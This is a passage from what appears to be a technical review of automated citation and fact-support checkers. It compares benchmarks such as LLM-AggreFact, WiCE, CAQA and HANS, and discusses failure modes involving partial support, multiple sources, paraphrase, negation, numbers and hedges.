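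The checkers also misestimated the error rates of whole systems, and it was hard to predict whether their estimates would be too high or too low. On summaries of interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68 and 72%. The two GPT models and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found too few errors in every system's summaries, while the two smaller MiniCheck models found too many. GPT-4-turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported sentences by 12.9 percentage points. The largest error for whole summaries was 29.8 points, because a summary counts as good only if every sentence has support, so missing one unsupported sentence can make a bad summary count as good. On RAGTruth text, the checkers consistently overestimated the error rates.

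These mistakes affect comparisons between systems less than the estimates themselves. Across the eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of pairs about whether the difference between the two systems was statistically significant, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B disagreed on 20%. Neither checker reversed a significant difference. Checkers are therefore fairly safe for telling a much better system from a much worse one, but less so for measuring a small improvement or deciding that a task is solved.

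One cause is that all five relied partly on shared wording. They tended to pass unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the source and to flag supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. They will therefore judge two systems by different standards if one copies more than the other.

Adjusting a checker's threshold can improve its estimate of a system's error rate, but choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the leaderboard metric, can make the estimate worse. Godbole and Jia set Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's threshold on one system's labelled output and applied it to five others. On RAGTruth's answers to web-search questions, the estimated error rates were off by an average of 14.4 points without tuning. Choosing the threshold that gave the right error rate for the first system cut this to 3.4 points for the other five, while choosing the one with the highest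 balanced accuracy raised it to 20.2.

They recommend that leaderboards publish both error rates for each dataset and show how well each checker estimates the error rates of whole systems. They also advise anyone who uses a checker on new material to label some of it by hand first. Claims such as "system A makes fewer unsupported statements than system B" require hand labels for some of the output of both systems.

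### LLM-AggreFact in late 2026

Newer models show the same pattern. Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 claims, 45 from each LLM-AggreFact dataset, to the decision model Jev and to GPT-6 Astra. The models' balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, but they disagreed on 15.2% of the claims. Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and flagged 18% of the supported ones, while GPT-6 Astra passed 14% and flagged 27%. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances, but it creates more work for human reviewers and costs far more to run.

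Both models were wrong about the same 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of those claims may be mislabeled. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort had almost no effect, but the prompt barred it from writing out any reasoning, so it might do better with a different prompt. The scores are lower than those on the full leaderboard, where Jev has 78.7%. Because there were so few claims per dataset, the margin of error was about five points either way.

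GauntletScore has the highest score on the full test set, at 79.5% (95% confidence interval 78.5 to 80.5%). Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed frontier model alone on about a tenth of the claims, where its 79.6% was not significantly different from GauntletScore's 80.0%. The leading scores are only about two points above the 77.4% that Godbole and Jia reported for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the development data, even though the underlying models have improved greatly. The newer scores could also be inflated, because the test labels are public and models may have seen them in training.

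The average also hides large differences between datasets. GauntletScore's results include both error rates for each one, so it is possible to work out what share of claims it would report as unsupported:

| Dataset | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged | Unsupported, by human label | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 95% | 58% | 10% | 10% |
| ClaimVerify | 86% | 69% | 27% | 29% |
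| LFQA | 90% | 89% | 41% | 43% |
| ExpertQA | 61% | 59% | 20% | 43% |
| RAGTruth | 85% | 91% | 8% | 21% |

On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore flagged 58 of the 558 summaries as unsupported, and people had labelled 57 that way. The totals nearly match because its 25 wrong flags offset the 24 unsupported summaries it missed. On RAGTruth, it found a much larger share of the unsupported claims, but these are so rare that only about one flag in three was correct. It flagged nearly three times as many claims as were unsupported.

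ExpertQA is still the hardest dataset. GauntletScore and the six single models with the highest averages all have a balanced accuracy between 59 and 61% on it, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. These checkers are very different, so their similar scores are probably due in part to the data. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest one explanation: the experts judged claims using knowledge and web pages that the checkers don't have. If so, better models will improve little on this dataset until someone supplies the missing text or relabels the claims.

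### The Deep-Research Citation Benchmark

LLM-AggreFact mostly contains text from older systems. Leung and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark to resemble the output of a research agent. It uses a long report on 25 topics, including black holes and beekeeping, with claims that link to live web pages. They altered about 60% of the claims using 19 kinds of edit, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or crediting the wrong person. A program then extracted 624 claim-page pairs, and eight language-model judges decided whether each page supported its claim.

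| Judge | F1, supported claims | 95% interval | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 0.65–0.79 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.615 |
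| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.590 |

Because all the intervals overlap, Leung and colleagues conclude that no judge is distinguishable from the rest on factual support. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because every judge evaluated the same 624 pairs, and a test on the pairs where two judges disagreed could detect a difference that is not apparent from the intervals.

The judges rejected most of the altered claims, from about 86% of those with the subtlest edits, such as playing down a number or mixing true and false details, to nearly 100% of those that stated the opposite of the truth. They rejected supported claims more often than they accepted altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%, and the other six judges fell in between. Leung and colleagues therefore consider excessive strictness the main problem.

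This fits GPT-OSS-120B better than GPT-5.4-mini. About 115 of the pairs (18.4%) had a supported claim. The published F1 scores and false rejection rates imply that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 of these and wrongly accepted about 12 of the 509 unsupported claims, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected about 21 supported claims and wrongly accepted about 71 unsupported ones. The two models have almost the same F1 but would be useful for quite different jobs.

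The low share of supported claims also makes the F1 scores hard to apply to real reports. If 80% of citations were good and each judge kept the same two error rates, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 would rise only to 0.69, while GPT-5.4-mini's would rise to 0.88. For every 1,000 citations, GPT-OSS-120B would flag about 570 for human review and miss 5 bad ones, while GPT-5.4-mini would flag about 320 and miss 28.

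The published detection rates are also incomplete because they cover only the altered claims. If about 60% of the claims were altered, some 250 were not, but only 115 claims had support. More than half of the unaltered claims must therefore have cited pages that didn't support them. These errors are probably closer to the mistakes of a real research agent than a deliberately changed date is.

All the pairs come from one constructed report, so the results may depend on how its text was written and edited. The human reviewer concentrated on decisions where the six labelling models disagreed, so a mistake that all six made could easily have gone uncorrected. Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the judges under test. Opus led on factual support overall, but on the pairs where the six models disagreed, its F1 fell from 0.750 to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780.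 This is consistent with Opus having gained a little from helping to label the pairs, although there were only 115 such decisions about support, and their mix of good and bad citations may differ from that of the full set.

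## Controlled tests: partial support, combined sources and inference

A checker's average score doesn't show which kinds of claim it gets wrong. In a controlled test, researchers know which part of a claim lacks evidence or how many sources it needs, because they labelled those details or built the examples themselves. Such tests are most useful when a passage supports only part of a claim, when the claim needs a second passage, or when it follows only with an extra step of reasoning.

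### Partial support

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed how much partial support a yes-or-no label can miss. It pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into an average of three subclaims, and crowd workers labelled each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported. The workers also marked the source sentences that supported each subclaim and any words in it that lacked support. A claim counts as supported only if all its subclaims are, and as unsupported only if none of them has any support.

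| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Subclaims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

With only two labels, 67% of the claims would count as unsupported, although more than four fifths of those have some support. These percentages don't describe Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues left out sentences that GPT-3.5 couldn't split and those that an older entailment model classified as fully supported. They kept only 16% of the claims they started with.

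Most of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors involved the label for partial support, so adding that third label is not enough. Checking each subclaim is more useful to an overseer because it shows which part of the sentence to correct.

Splitting also helped the entailment models. For one T5 model, the chance of scoring a random supported claim above a random unsupported one rose from 79% to 83%. A larger model improved about as much on WiCE but did slightly worse on one of three other datasets.

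The program still has to combine the subclaims' scores into one verdict. Kamoi and colleagues used the harmonic mean because taking the lowest score was too sensitive to single mistakes. But the harmonic mean can again hide partial support. If three subclaims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the claim fails on its lowest score but passes on its harmonic mean of 0.54.

Splitting can itself create or hide an error. In a check of 700 claims, 8.6% had a subclaim that was wrong or information that no subclaim contained. One Wikipedia sentence reported that the company chosen for a production was Shine Limited, which Elisabeth Murdoch, a former executive of the broadcaster BSkyB, had set up after leaving BSkyB. GPT-3.5 produced three subclaims:

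1. The company chosen was Shine Limited.
2. Former BSkyB executive Elisabeth Murdoch set up Shine Limited.
3. Elisabeth Murdoch "quit as broadcaster".

The subclaims omit the word "after", so all three could pass even if the source said that Murdoch set up the company before leaving BSkyB, which would make the original sentence wrong. The third subclaim could also be wrongly rejected because, read alone, it suggests that Murdoch presented programmes, which a source about an executive's resignation wouldn't support.

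One remedy is to make the link between two facts a separate subclaim. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example of a company that bought two startups as part of its expansion into healthcare. The first subclaim covers the purchases, and the second covers their role in the expansion. VeriTrail uses the subclaims only as context and gives its verdict on the whole claim, which limits the effect of a bad split.

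Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that unsplit statements sometimes passed when the evidence supported only part of them. The best level of detail may vary between checkers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) starts from earlier findings that the way a program splits claims affects its verdicts but doesn't consistently improve them.

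How evidence is paired with subclaims may explain some of these mixed results. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 subclaims, and annotators marked the evidence for each one. Splitting significantly improved verdicts on whole rumours only when each subclaim came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every subclaim didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. When the subclaim labels contained mistakes, "unverified" labels harmed the final verdict less than confident but wrong ones.

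The task was to judge whether rumours were true, which is not quite the same as checking citations. People had also already picked out the right evidence sentences, which a working checker would have to find itself.

### CAQA: examples built from a database

Human labelling limited WiCE to about 2,000 claims. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* avoids most of this work by constructing examples whose labels are known in advance. Its benchmark, CAQA, uses Freebase, a database that stores each fact as a link between two things, such as a film and its director. The researchers began with existing questions and the links that answer them, and added further links to many of the questions. They then edited the links to produce four categories of support:

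- *Supportive*: the evidence keeps every link needed for the answer.
- *Partially supportive*: the evidence lacks one of the needed links or a chain of them.
- *Contradictory*: a different answer of the same type replaces the correct one.
- *Irrelevant*: the evidence concerns the same subject but has unrelated facts.

ChatGPT turned the links into prose. In one partially supportive example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the passage mentions only that Ledger stars in the film.

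CAQA has 161,174 examples, which also differ in how the evidence fits together. The questions in this table are illustrations:

| Complexity | How the evidence supports the answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One citation is enough | Who released *Wonderwall Music*? |
| Union | Independent facts each support part of the answer | Which albums did Harrison release in 1968 and 1969? |
| Intersection | Several facts point to the same answer | Which musician was born in 1943 and released *Wonderwall Music*? |
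| Concatenation | One fact leads to the next | Where was the composer of *Wonderwall Music* born? |

These are F1 scores for some of the checkers. The prompted models received a few worked examples.

| Checker | Supportive | Partially supportive | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
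| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on CAQA | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

GPT-4 scored 0.52 on partial support, the best result without fine-tuning. The prompted models often mistook partial support for full support, apparently because the claim and passage shared keywords. For example, a model accepted a claim about a video game's soundtrack because the passage named the game and its designer.

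The researchers conclude that checkers usually do worse on complex evidence. This pattern is clearer for the GPT models than for others. GPT-4 scored 0.75 on single citations and 0.47 to 0.56 on the other three kinds, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.63 on single citations and 0.59 to 0.64 on the rest. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the researchers couldn't delete part of the evidence when there was only one link. The single-citation examples should therefore contain no cases of partial support, the hardest category.

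Fine-tuning almost solved the benchmark, although concatenation remained the hardest kind, at 0.85 for the fine-tuned Llama model. The improvement largely disappeared on 215 examples from ALCE, which the researchers labelled with the same four categories. Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned on CAQA, scored 0.93 overall on CAQA but 0.38 on the ALCE examples, and its score on partial support fell from 0.92 to 0.24. A little further training on ALCE examples raised the two lower scores to 0.52 and 0.36. Much of what the model had learned was probably specific to how ChatGPT writes up database facts.

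Fine-tuning also didn't teach the models to identify which facts had support. In 200 partially supportive examples, people found that the passages supported 58% of the separate facts in the answers. GPT-4, given no worked examples, was too lenient and accepted 84%. Three models fine-tuned on CAQA accepted only 18 or 19%, so they must have rejected most of the facts that people accepted. They had learned to label a whole answer as partly supported, but they would have been little help in finding which facts needed correcting.

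### Claims that need several sources

Suppose a report states, "The founder of Acme was born in Alder," and cites two passages. One names Mira Novak as the founder, and the other gives Alder as Novak's birthplace. The passages support the claim only when combined. This example adapts one from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026).

A program can check each citation separately, keep the highest score from any passage, or join the passages into one premise. The table compares these methods on three versions of the evidence, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5:

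| Passages | Does the evidence support the claim? | Each passage alone | Highest score | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mira Novak founded Acme." "Mira Novak was born in Alder." | Yes, together | 0.05 and 0.30: flags both citations | 0.30: false rejection | 0.94: correct |
| "Mira Novak founded Acme in 2015." "The painter Mira Novak (1840–1902) was born in Alder." | No | 0.05 and 0.25: correct | 0.25: correct | 0.71: false acceptance |
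| "Acme's founder was born in Alder." "Acme makes bicycles." | Yes, the first passage does | 0.96 and 0.01: correct | 0.96: correct, but misses the useless citation | 0.95: correct, but misses the useless citation |

Joining the passages is the only method that accepts the first claim, but it can also combine facts about two people who share a name. ALCE joins the passages and then removes each citation in turn, which gives the right result for the first and third versions but would still accept the second.

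If the claim were that Acme's founder was born in France, the program would need a third passage showing that Alder is in France. That passage mentions neither Acme nor its founder, so a program that selects evidence by its similarity to the claim could easily leave it out. The checker would then reject a supported claim even if it combined all the passages it received.

WiCE provides some evidence on how much this selection matters. Claims with at least some support drew on 3.1 source sentences on average. An entailment model without fine-tuning reached an F1 of 0.48 for supported claims when the program kept the highest score from any single sentence, and 0.64 when it used longer chunks. After fine-tuning, F1 was 0.72 with the best chunk, 0.73 with the seven most promising sentences joined together, and 0.78 with the joined sentences that people had marked as evidence. Finding the right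 sentences therefore mattered more than choosing between the best chunk and a joined text.

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines similar failures in systems that search and reason over several steps. Its checker uses a language model to find a relevant quote and an entailment model to test it against the claim. It labels a faulty step as a contradicted claim, irrelevant evidence or a *missing bridge*, meaning the evidence is relevant but doesn't yet establish the claim.

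In one case, a system found that Heinrich Kuhn was a British physicist and Elfie Pertramer a German actress, and concluded that they came from different countries. Kuhn was born in Germany. StepGap correctly flagged a missing bridge, because "British physicist" didn't establish where he came from.

Two of StepGap's error types are especially relevant to citation checking:

- *Mismatched level of detail.* The passage gives a birth year when the claim needs a full date, or a district when it needs a municipality. The checker sees a related fact about the right person or place and passes the step. This accounted for 6 of 13 questions that the system answered wrongly without StepGap flagging any step.
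- *Comparisons that need several steps.* To decide which of two people died later, a checker needs both dates. StepGap tests each piece of evidence separately, finds that none establishes the answer, and may report a missing bridge that isn't there. This is the same false rejection as in the first row of the Acme table.

StepGap's overall accuracy was modest. On 181 hand-labelled steps, its F1 for detecting faulty steps was 0.72, but 59% of the steps were faulty, so a checker that flagged every step would have scored 0.74. Its balanced accuracy was 61%. The error types are therefore more informative than the overall score.

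### Under-citation

A check can also fail because the writer cited too little of the available evidence. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, tested this with logic puzzles from the P-FOLIO dataset. Each puzzle has a short list of premises, and a person wrote the steps to the conclusion, citing the premises or earlier steps behind each one.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to translate the steps into formal logic, then used a program called a solver to test whether each step followed from the premises it cited. The solver checks whether the premises could all be true while the step is false. If that is impossible, the premises entail the step.

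Of 1,305 steps tested, 230 failed. Ansari and Liza then tested these 230 against all the original premises of their puzzles, and 191 passed. They examined the other 39 by hand:

| Result for the 230 failed steps | Steps |
|---|---|
| The full set of premises entails the step | 191 |
| The person's reasoning was wrong | 21 |
| o3-mini mistranslated the step | 11 |
| The dataset's formal version of a premise was wrong | 7 |

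In one puzzle, the first premise describes Heinrich Schmidt as a German politician, and the second lists his membership of two parliaments. Together they support the correct conclusion that some German politician belonged to both parliaments. The writer's citation was incomplete because it included only the second premise, which doesn't mention Schmidt's nationality or profession.

The solver correctly flagged the 191 steps, because the cited premises didn't entail them. But treating every flag as faulty reasoning would have been badly wrong. A second check against all the available evidence can separate claims that need another citation from claims that may need deleting. The same distinction matters for partially supported clinical answers, because the missing detail is often elsewhere in the guidelines.

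The proportion of 191 in 230 probably doesn't carry over to web citations. The puzzles have only a few premises and contain everything needed for the answer, whereas a research agent may have read hundreds of pages without finding evidence for its claim. Ansari and Liza also excluded nearly half of the puzzles they could otherwise have used, because the formal premises didn't establish the expected conclusion.

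### How much inference to allow

In a sample of 127 subclaims from WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues judged that 53% required some inference about the situation the source described. A checker that accepts only explicit statements will reject many of these, but one that makes whatever inferences a claim needs will accept claims that the source doesn't establish.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured the drawbacks of making a checker more cautious. They tested 193 claims based on Wikipedia and 100 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. The judge, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters, received evidence selected by human annotators, so search errors had almost no effect. It decided whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim, and a program then applied four rules. One rule required the judge to have marked at least one passage, with enough confidence, as pointing to its verdict. Another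 required a second review if the claim seemed to report what someone had said. If a verdict broke a rule, the program changed it to "not enough information".

The rules barely changed accuracy on the Wikipedia claims, with 149 correct verdicts before and 150 after. On the real-world claims, correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. The review of reported statements did the most harm, because seven of the ten verdicts it overturned had been correct. In one of those seven, about the share of revenue that goes to Nigeria's states, the program had mistaken "states" for a reporting verb.

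The rule about individual passages caused a familiar error in two cases. In both, the judge correctly accepted a claim that two passages supported together, but the program overturned the verdict because the judge had marked each passage as only partial support.

The study compares the same replies before and after the rules, so random variation between runs can't explain the loss. But the test is small, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing their system. When they applied an earlier version of the rules to ten different judges, the effect over all 293 claims ranged from four more correct verdicts to fifteen fewer. The effect depended largely on how reliably each model filled in the fields that the rules checked.

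The judge also withheld 15 verdicts on its own, although it had all the evidence that the annotators had used. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that it demanded stronger proof than they did, and that whether it was wrong depends on the labelling policy. But these cases differ. One way to sort them is to write down the premise that the checker would need to reach the other verdict, then see where that premise could come from:

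| Where the missing premise is | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the cited passages | Two counts from which a reader can calculate the claimed percentage | The checker made an error |
| In evidence the writer had but didn't cite | Heinrich Schmidt's nationality | The citation is incomplete |
| In outside knowledge | Only one airline operated from an airport | The answer depends on what the reader may assume |
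| In a rule about what counts as evidence | A story began on a satirical website, so it is false | The answer depends on the labelling policy |

The airline example comes from StepGap. A passage reported that the terminal at Whitehorse in Canada handled 294,000 passengers, and the claim applied this number to the airline that flew there. A checker made only of language-model prompts rejected the claim. Ji and colleagues counted the rejection as an error because, by their account, only one commercial airline operated from the terminal. That fact isn't in the passage, so the rejection is defensible under a strict reading of AIS.

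Human agreement is another useful test. If trained assessors using the same written rule agree with each other but not with the checker, the checker is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the rule may be unclear. Ji and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on whether a step was faulty (kappa 0.70), but less well on which steps had a missing bridge (0.43), though there were only nine such cases.

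Some labels depend on inferences that a careful reader would not make. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, one claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The evidence described it as science fiction, and the dataset's label was "refuted". The judge answered that there was not enough information, which counted as an error even though a film can be both horror and science fiction.

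## Controlled tests: paraphrase, negation, numbers and hedging

A checker may reject a faithful paraphrase because it shares few words with the passage, or accept an unsupported claim because it repeats nearly all of the passage's words. For example, if the passage reads, "The council sued the contractor over the leaking roof," a checker may wrongly accept the claim "The contractor sued the council over the leaking roof."

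| Claim | Supported? | Words shared with the passage | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council sued the contractor over the leaking roof. | Yes | All | None |
| The local authority took the builder to court because the roof let in water. | Yes | "The" and "roof" | False rejection |
| The contractor sued the council over the leaking roof. | No | All | False acceptance |

The first claim forms a minimal pair with each of the others. The second paraphrases it, and the third uses the same words to say something different. A program that only counted shared words would get both wrong.

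### Shortcuts in early entailment models

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) tested whether a model could guess the label of an inference example without seeing the premise. It used SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for which crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

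The workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "no" or "never", and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the neutral hypothesis was that she did it to help provide for her family. Models that read both texts seemed to use these clues too. The best of three models was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the simple classifier had guessed correctly and on 72.7% of the rest, though some of the rest may just have been harder.

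Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six datasets and gained nothing on the other four. On one dataset it reached 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both texts (80.6%). The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses, but the researchers found no general link between the gains and how the datasets were built.

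A citation checker that relies on clues in the claim's wording would tend to give a claim the same verdict whatever page it cited. Developers can test for this by swapping in an unrelated passage. The risk remains because *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in examples written by language models, and developers now train small checkers on such text. MiniCheck's paired training examples reduce this risk somewhat, since the same claim appears with both labels.

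McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for the other shortcut, word overlap. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. It targets three false assumptions:

| What the model assumes a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis it would wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
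| Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each assumption, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, then one of the best. All four were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped the subject and object, the same error as in the third claim about the roof.

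The training data partly explains this. MultiNLI has 2,158 examples where the overlap assumption gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

Small models trained in the ordinary way still behave like this. In *UNMASK* (2026), a small version of BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailment HANS pairs that test the first assumption. A method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, about the level of guessing, and results differed widely between three runs. The citation checkers now in use are far larger and were trained on different data, so these figures don't apply to them.

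### Paraphrase and copying in newer checkers

Newer checkers still lean on shared wording, as Godbole and Jia found. A narrower question is whether rewording a text is enough to change its score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite 711 human-written summaries in seven ways that were meant to preserve the facts. They then compared the scores of six checkers before and after. These are some of the average scores for summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights:

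| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Rewritten with negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's scores but lowered those of AlignScore and SummaC-Conv by more than a quarter. On summaries of stories and scientific papers, paraphrasing changed each checker's average score by at most 0.04.

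This looks better than what Godbole and Jia found, but the tests differ. The summaries were already largely in their writers' own words, so GPT-4o was rewording paraphrases, and the test didn't compare a paraphrase with a copy.

General language models can also read too literally. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had two models from 2024 list what 30 short texts stated or implied, and asked people to classify the same statements. For texts about social situations, the model treated 9.9% of Mistral Large 2's statements as inferences while people considered them explicit. The reverse was true of 2.8%. The two figures were about equal for shorter, more factual texts. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) also links low word overlap to lower accuracy, but accuracy was lower for longer sentences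 too.

There is clearer evidence of the opposite error, accepting a citation because the wording or topic matches. Besides changing page numbers, Verma replaced some legal citations with citations of other cases. The closer the substitute was to the original, the fewer bad citations the fourteen model configurations caught:

| Substitute citation in a court opinion | Bad citations caught |
|---|---|
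| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% |
| Another case cited in the same opinion | 74–93% |
| Another page of the right case | 37–61% |

Some of the missed substitutes may have supported the claim by chance, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84 to 88% of the time. But many misses were clear errors. When GPT-5 accepted the wrong page for a claim containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, and an ordinary text search would have caught these errors.

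Unlike a stricter prompt, more reasoning reduced both kinds of error. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages, up from 48.5%, and its false rejections fell from 15.6% to 13.1%.

### Common wording errors

In each row below, the claim closely resembles the passage but isn't supported by it. The quantifier example simplifies an error that the developers of *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks research papers, planted in a finished paper. The last two examples come from De Santis and colleagues.

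| Construction | Passage | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The trial did not show that the drug works. | The trial showed that the drug does not work. |
| Quantifier | The filter did better on one dataset at both noise levels, and on the other at the higher level. | The filter did better at every noise level on both datasets. |
| Scope | Only members can vote by post. | Members can vote only by post. |
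| Number or unit | Unemployment rose from 10% to 12%. | Unemployment rose by 2%. |
| Date | The law passed in 2023 and takes effect in 2027. | The law took effect in 2023. |
| Cause | People who drank more coffee had fewer strokes. | Drinking coffee prevents strokes. |
| Hedge | The drug may reduce pain. | The drug reduces pain. |
| Reported speech | The sales associate accused the girl of stealing. | The girl stole. |
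| Unrealised event | The man anticipated cold weather on his trip. | The man had cold weather on his trip. |

Recent judges seem to catch many errors of this general kind. In the benchmark by Leung and colleagues, they rejected most of the altered claims, which included wrong dates, wrong numbers, reversed causation and overgeneralisation. There is much less evidence on particular constructions.

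**Negation.** Many of the halved scores in the test by Mujahid and colleagues may be correct. GPT-4o was supposed to introduce negations without changing the meaning, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but in a published example it changed a statement that certain models learn from observations of fluid dynamics to say that they do not. An entailment model classified 54 to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with at most about 5% for any other kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences seem to contradict the original. That doesn't justify a plain reversal like the one in the example, and without human labels nobody can tell how much of the drop was a mistake.

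In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded answers to negated questions, and its verdicts closely matched human verdicts on a sample of 240 examples. However, grading an answer is a different task from checking whether a source supports a claim.

**Quantifiers and scope.** Leung and colleagues' set of overgeneralised claims comes closest to measuring how well current judges handle quantifiers and scope. It doesn't isolate single words such as "every" or "only", so a judge could do well on it and still get the voting example wrong.

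**Numbers, units and dates.** *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges notice a faulty step in a chain of reasoning, often one with a swapped number or mathematical operator. Accuracy ranged from 81 to 100% depending on the type of edit, and did not fall steadily as the edited step became more similar to the original. This suggests that overlap affects these judges less than it affected the HANS models, at least for explicit arithmetic. Neither this test nor the one by Leung and colleagues separately examines unit conversions, acceptable rounding or the difference between percent and percentage points. A checker can also be too strict, for instance by rejecting "one in five" when the source gives 20%.

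**Causes.** Treating a correlation as a cause, as in the coffee example, is a subtler error than reversing cause and effect, because it keeps the direction of the relationship and changes only its type. None of these tests gives a separate detection rate for this error, although systems can easily make it when summarising research.

When a claim drops a hedge from its source, the correct label is usually neutral. A passage saying that a drug "may reduce pain" neither supports nor contradicts "The drug reduces pain". Neutral can be the hardest label for a judge to get right. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B judged whether answers agreed with a claim, and its F1 was 0.95 for agreement, 0.93 for disagreement and 0.80 for neutral answers. Hedges may also mislead the judge. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025)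 lists speculative words such as "might", in either text, among the features that pull models towards entailment.

Language models can change how strongly a claim is stated when they write. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a language model rewrote research papers with the aim of leaving every claim unchanged, but none of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed the checks. The failures involved altered hedges, altered qualifications about what was new, and plans presented as achievements or achievements presented as plans. Zhang and colleagues also found overstatement in clinical answers.

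**Reported speech and unrealised events.** De Santis and colleagues also ran their models' statements through DeBERTa, an entailment model trained on MultiNLI, with the original text as the premise. In one text, Robin knows Kai wants her to like an outfit, so she tells Kai that she loves it. The language model listed "Robin loves outfit" as a fact and DeBERTa labelled it as entailed, but people marked it wrong. DeBERTa also labelled as entailed the statements that the accused girl had stolen and that the man had experienced cold weather.

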